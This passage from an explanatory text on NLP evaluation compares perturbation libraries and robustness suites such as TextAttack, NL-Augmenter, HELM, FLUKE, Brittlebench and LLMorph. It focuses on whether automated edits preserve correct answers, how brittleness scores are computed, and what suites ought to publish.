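9. **Repair the rule.** If a type of edit exceeds the tolerance, correct the program or leave that type out, then check a new sample. Deleting only the faults that people found isn't enough. If 3 out of 100 checked variants are faulty, a set of 10,000 probably contains about 300.

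## Perturbation libraries and robustness suites

A perturbation library is a collection of ready-made edits that can run on any dataset. A robustness suite adds test items, scoring and usually a report. Both save evaluators from writing perturbations from scratch and make results easier to compare. But the people who wrote an edit never saw most of the tasks others now use it on, so it may change the correct answer on some of them.

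### What a library can standardise

In 2020, most attacks on text classifiers had their own code, and researchers tested them on different data and models. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) described a library that builds any attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that chooses among them. Because attacks share a framework, a bug needs fixing only once. Some earlier programs edited text after splitting it into word pieces, and could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack edits the original text instead.

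Later libraries standardised more of the details. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) put the settings in one file, which could, for example, set the rate of simulated scanning errors to 0.3 and list the edits to apply in sequence. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collected edits from more than a hundred contributors and required each edit to have the same form, with a random seed, a maximum number of outputs, and a list of suitable tasks and languages.

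No library can show whether an edit suits a particular user's task. For example, one edit in NL-Augmenter replaces sums of money, and its listed uses include text classification. Changing a sum in a news story doesn't change the story's topic, but it does change the answer to "How much did the company pay?" The edit is tagged "possible-meaning-alteration" and "high-precision". High precision means only that the edit reliably does what its author intended, which here is to change the sum.

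### The older libraries

These four are now mainly of historical interest, though people still use the attacks and edits they collected.

| Library | Contents | Built-in check | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList (2020) | Templates and tools for writing invariance and directional tests | The tester states how the output should behave | Left to the tester |
| TextAttack (2020) | 16 published attacks | Constraints that differ between attacks | Separate studies of some attacks |
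| TextFlint (2021) | 20 general and 60 task-specific edits, for 12 tasks | Perplexity, share of words replaced, edit distance, embedding similarity, word overlap | Ratings of plausibility and grammar |
| NL-Augmenter (2021) | 117 edits and 23 filters for selecting items | Test cases and a code review | Contributors' own tags |

None of the automatic checks tests whether the correct answer stayed the same. TextAttack's constraints also vary by attack. Its version of TextFooler limits how far the new words and the new text can be from the originals, while its version of PWWS has no similarity limit and only avoids replacing common function words. Readers therefore learn little about how strictly a study filtered its edits from the fact that it used TextAttack. TextFlint's human ratings measure plausibility and grammaticality, which a variant can have even when its correct answer has changed.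 For example, "The acting is enthusiastic" is plausible and grammatical, but it is a bad variant of "the acting is amateurish" because it changes the sentiment from negative to positive.

*Robustness Gym* (2021) combined edits, attacks, existing test sets and selected subsets of a dataset in one interface. It took its edits from other libraries, as Dhole and colleagues point out, so it also inherited any faults in those edits.

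NL-Augmenter deliberately includes edits that change the meaning, such as removing a negation or swapping subject and object, so the whole collection shouldn't be run against the old labels. Its tags are only a rough guide to which edits preserve meaning. On small fine-tuned models of the time, 22 edits tagged as highly meaning-preserving caused a larger average drop in performance than 20 tagged as possibly changing the meaning. The tags could still be right, because an edit that a reader barely notices can badly disrupt a model. Replacing letters with look-alikes cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy from 94% to 56%, so the size of a drop is not evidence of whether an edit was valid.

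Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, tests every model with the same small set of edits. Its robustness edits include lower-casing, extra spaces and common misspellings. Its fairness edits change names, gendered words or dialect, and are valid only if identity doesn't affect the correct answer. HELM scores each item by the model's worst result across the versions, so a single invalid variant can determine the item's score.

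PromptBench, a Python library from 2024, covers only changes to the instructions, according to a comparison by Romanou and colleagues. Rewording the instructions leaves the question intact, so the correct answer is less likely to change, provided that the new instructions still describe the same task. Research code often stops working as the packages it depends on change, so it is worth checking when the developers of any of these older libraries last updated it before using it.

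### FLUKE

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter test items one small edit at a time. The 17 kinds of edit include changes to spelling, word formation, sentence structure, meaning and dialect. A program discarded variants that had changed more than the edit required, leaving about 100 of each kind for each task.

For the four classification tasks, crowd workers checked the variants in two stages. They first judged whether GPT-4o had made the requested edit and whether the result was fluent. They accepted 93% of the changes to a casual style, but only 59% of the edits that swapped two people's roles and 50% of those that replaced a word with a derived one, such as "killed" with "assassinated". Workers then labeled the accepted variants without seeing the old label, and the researchers removed items that the workers found unclear. Items whose answer had changed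 stayed in the test with a new label.

This second stage gives the share of labels that an edit changes in each task:

| Edit | Sentiment | Contradictions in dialogue | Who a pronoun refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a negation | 53% | 41% | 49% |
| "Bob sued Bill" → "Bill sued Bob" | – | 33% | 82% |

One tag per edit, as in NL-Augmenter, can't express the difference between 33% and 82%.

The effect on models also differed by task. FLUKE's score is the percentage of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are the results for GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study:

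| Edit | Finding names | Pronouns | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and things from other regions | 22.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Capitalisation | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 8.3 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Negation | 10.5 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 23.0 |

These figures aren't drops in accuracy. In the first row, most models were usually better at identifying the unfamiliar names than the original ones. With about 100 items per cell, differences of a few points may be chance, and the score includes any answers that would have changed if the model had been given the same question twice. Even so, an evaluator who tried capitalisation only on mathematics problems would have missed its effect on the other tasks.

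For mathematics and instruction-following, Otmakhova and colleagues skipped the first stage and checked the variants themselves. One of the edits they call innocuous changes "Rewrite the following text" to "Rewrite and transform the following text". This keeps the checkable requirement, such as a number of bullet points, but slightly changes the request.

### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues released in October 2026, adds edits to an existing program for running benchmarks. It has four groups of edits:

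- **Word-level edits** add typos or extra spaces, delete function words, or split and merge words.
- **Padding** adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt, five of them by default.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** has GPT-4o change the words, the sentence structure or anything it likes.

The table shows results averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the percentage-point drop from the most damaging edit in the group, so a typical edit did less harm.

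| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Some of the largest drops may be partly failures to answer in the required format. The scoring program reads only an option placed between special markers. When the prompt contained worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below the roughly 20 to 25% expected from guessing. It had probably stopped producing answers the program could read. Failing to follow the format is a real weakness, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the questions.

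#### Splitting the variance

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it always fails the same items or fails different ones depending on the wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly in a given version and 0 if it doesn't. With D for the item and P for the version, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first part, the item part, is the variance between items in the share of versions the model solves. The second, the prompt part, is the average variance within an item. An item that the model solves in a share s of its versions contributes s(1 − s) to this average. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

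The score was about half for most of the open models, and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. But it depends on how many items a model always fails, as two invented models show:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Items solved in every version | 80% | 40% |
| Items solved in half the versions | 20% | 20% |
| Items never solved | 0% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Item part | 0.04 | 0.20 |
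| Prompt part | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brittleness score | 56% | 20% |

Both models give inconsistent answers on a fifth of the items, yet the ratio makes the strong one look nearly three times as brittle. The same effect appears in benchmarks. The prompt part accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this is because many models can already solve most of its questions. It is therefore better to report the prompt part alongside the ratio.

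The prompt part of the variance also includes random variation between runs, since each model answered each version only once, and variation caused by invalid variants. If a perfect model were marked wrong on a few invalid variants scattered at random among an item's 15 edited versions, more than 90% of its variance would count as brittleness.

#### What the 99.8% covers

GPT-5, acting as an LLM judge, found 99.8% of 2,400 Brittlebench variants still answerable. This check covered only four word-level edits on six benchmarks. In the five variants GPT-5 rejected, an edit had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that expressed a relation between quantities.

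All five faults occurred in two benchmarks and two kinds of edit, so they came from two to four of the 24 combinations of benchmark and edit. The average fault rate in those combinations was between 1.25% and 2.5%, which is still low but roughly six to twelve times the overall rate.

The human results are harder to reconcile with 99.8%. The three experts agreed with each other 89.2% of the time. Raters can disagree about a variant only if at least one of them finds a fault in it, so the experts must have objected to a fair number. They also disagreed with GPT-5 on 6% of the variants. If GPT-5 accepted nearly everything in that sample too, the experts rejected most of the variants in dispute and GPT-5 accepted them. The sample may have included deliberately faulty variants, which would explain the discrepancy, but the paper mentions those only for its check of paraphrases. It gives no validity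 rate from the experts alone.

If 6% of variants had lost their correct answer, that alone could lower Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy of 78.6% by up to 4.7 points. Its accuracy fell by 4.3 points with typos and by 4.6 with missing function words, so lost answers could account for both drops. The 6.5-point drop with extra spaces is better evidence of fragility, because all the letters were still there in the right order and a patient reader could recover the question.

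Brittlebench's criterion, that the question still has its expected answer, also leaves several things unchecked:

- **Difficulty.** An edit can keep the answer and create a form gap. The explanatory paraphrases raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 2.1 points, perhaps because they made the questions easier.
- **Naturalness.** Few people put five quotation marks at each end of a question.
- **The skill tested.** A multiple-choice question can change substantially and still have the answer C.

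The judged sample doesn't cover every benchmark either. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. The edits broke variable names in the prompts, and models copied the broken names into their programs, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". Romanou and colleagues treat this as brittleness, but a name that the program must reproduce exactly should be a protected span, so the drop may be due as much to faulty edits as to fragile models.

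#### Harmless paraphrases and changed rankings

Paraphrasing barely affected most of the models, and Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may be robust to free rewording, or GPT-4o's paraphrases may have been easier than the original questions, either because GPT-4o standardised the language or because models do better on model-written text. If the paraphrases were easier, the test would understate the models' sensitivity to rewording.

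Neither explanation fits every result. GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on the paraphrases. Llama-3.1-70B gained about 2 points when the prompt contained only the question, but lost between 3 and 4 when it included worked examples. Human-written paraphrases of the same questions would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This count includes cases in which only two neighbouring models swapped places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Average correlations with the original ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for added line breaks. Line breaks and quotation marks reordered the models substantially, while several other edits made only minor changes.

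### LLMorph

LLMorph, from Cho and colleagues, implements 36 of the 191 metamorphic relations in their catalogue. They used these to run about 560,000 tests across four tasks and three older models. Simple code made some of the edits, such as adding a sentence, and the language model Hermes 2 made the more complex ones.

The models violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests. The rate ranged from almost zero for some relations to 80% for one that swaps two entities and expects the relationship between them to reverse. In about 27% of cases, the test passed even though the original answer was wrong, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both versions.

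Three of the researchers then examined 967 violations by hand and judged that 62% were real faults. (The paper's introduction and Terragni's later column give the number examined as 937.) They had drawn up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The 62% therefore averages over combinations, and the share of real faults among all violations could be quite different.

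Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. Others came from errors in comparing the outputs, such as when the program treated "unknown" and another way of declining to answer as different answers.

#### Why rerunning doesn't expose a faulty edit

Rerunning a failed test is a standard way to find out whether the failure was a fluke. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, using the same edited texts. For the violations that people had examined, the share that failed all ten times was:

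| Cause of the violation | Failed all ten times |
|---|---|
| Real fault in the model | 21% |
| Faulty edit | 46% |
| Error in comparing outputs | 0% to 11%, depending on the type |

Rerunning a failed test generates a new answer from the model but reuses the same edited question. If a program has changed the coin question so that its answer is 16, a good model will answer 16 every time and fail every time, because the recorded answer is still 8. A real weakness in the model may cause failures on only some attempts. An evaluator who keeps only the items that fail in all ten runs will therefore keep a faulty edit about twice as often as a real weakness.

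It is more useful to vary the edit, since it may be wrong. The evaluator can generate a new edit of the same item with a different seed, and if the failure disappears, someone should read the first edit. A cross-model audit like the one in FormInv can also help.

### What a suite should publish

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without a record of how the variants were made. The record should include the version of the code and of the packages it calls. Brittlebench takes most of its word-level edits from another library, AugLy, so an update to AugLy could alter the typos even if Brittlebench's code stayed the same. The record should also include the settings. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of typos, compared with 5% or 10% in some other studies.

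The record should also include the order of the edits. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in succession to questions for Qwen3-8B, the effect of some pairs depended on which edit came first.

A seed is enough to reproduce edits made by ordinary code, but it may not be when a language model writes the variants. Hermes 2, for instance, didn't accept a seed. When a seed isn't enough, the suite should include the variants, along with the prompt and exact model used to write them.

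The suite should also report how many texts each edit changed. One of NL-Augmenter's edits altered about 1% of a set of film-review sentences, so the classifier's unchanged score is not evidence of robustness.

Finally, every combination of edit and task needs its own counts. Here is an invented record for one edit that swaps the roles of two people in a sentence and keeps the old label:

| | Topic of the text | Who a pronoun refers to |
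|---|---|---|
| Original items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Text unchanged by the edit | 40 | 40 |
| Rejected by the filter | 110 | 610 |
| Variants in the test | 850 | 350 |
| Random sample that people checked | 150 | 150 |
| Original label still correct | 147 | 120 |
| Validity rate | 98% | 80% |

Averaging the two validity rates gives 89%, which describes neither task. Rejecting variants has left the pronoun test covering only 35% of the original items, and these may be easier or harder than the rest. Publishing the rejected variants as well would let others check whether the filter removed faulty edits or merely unusual ones.
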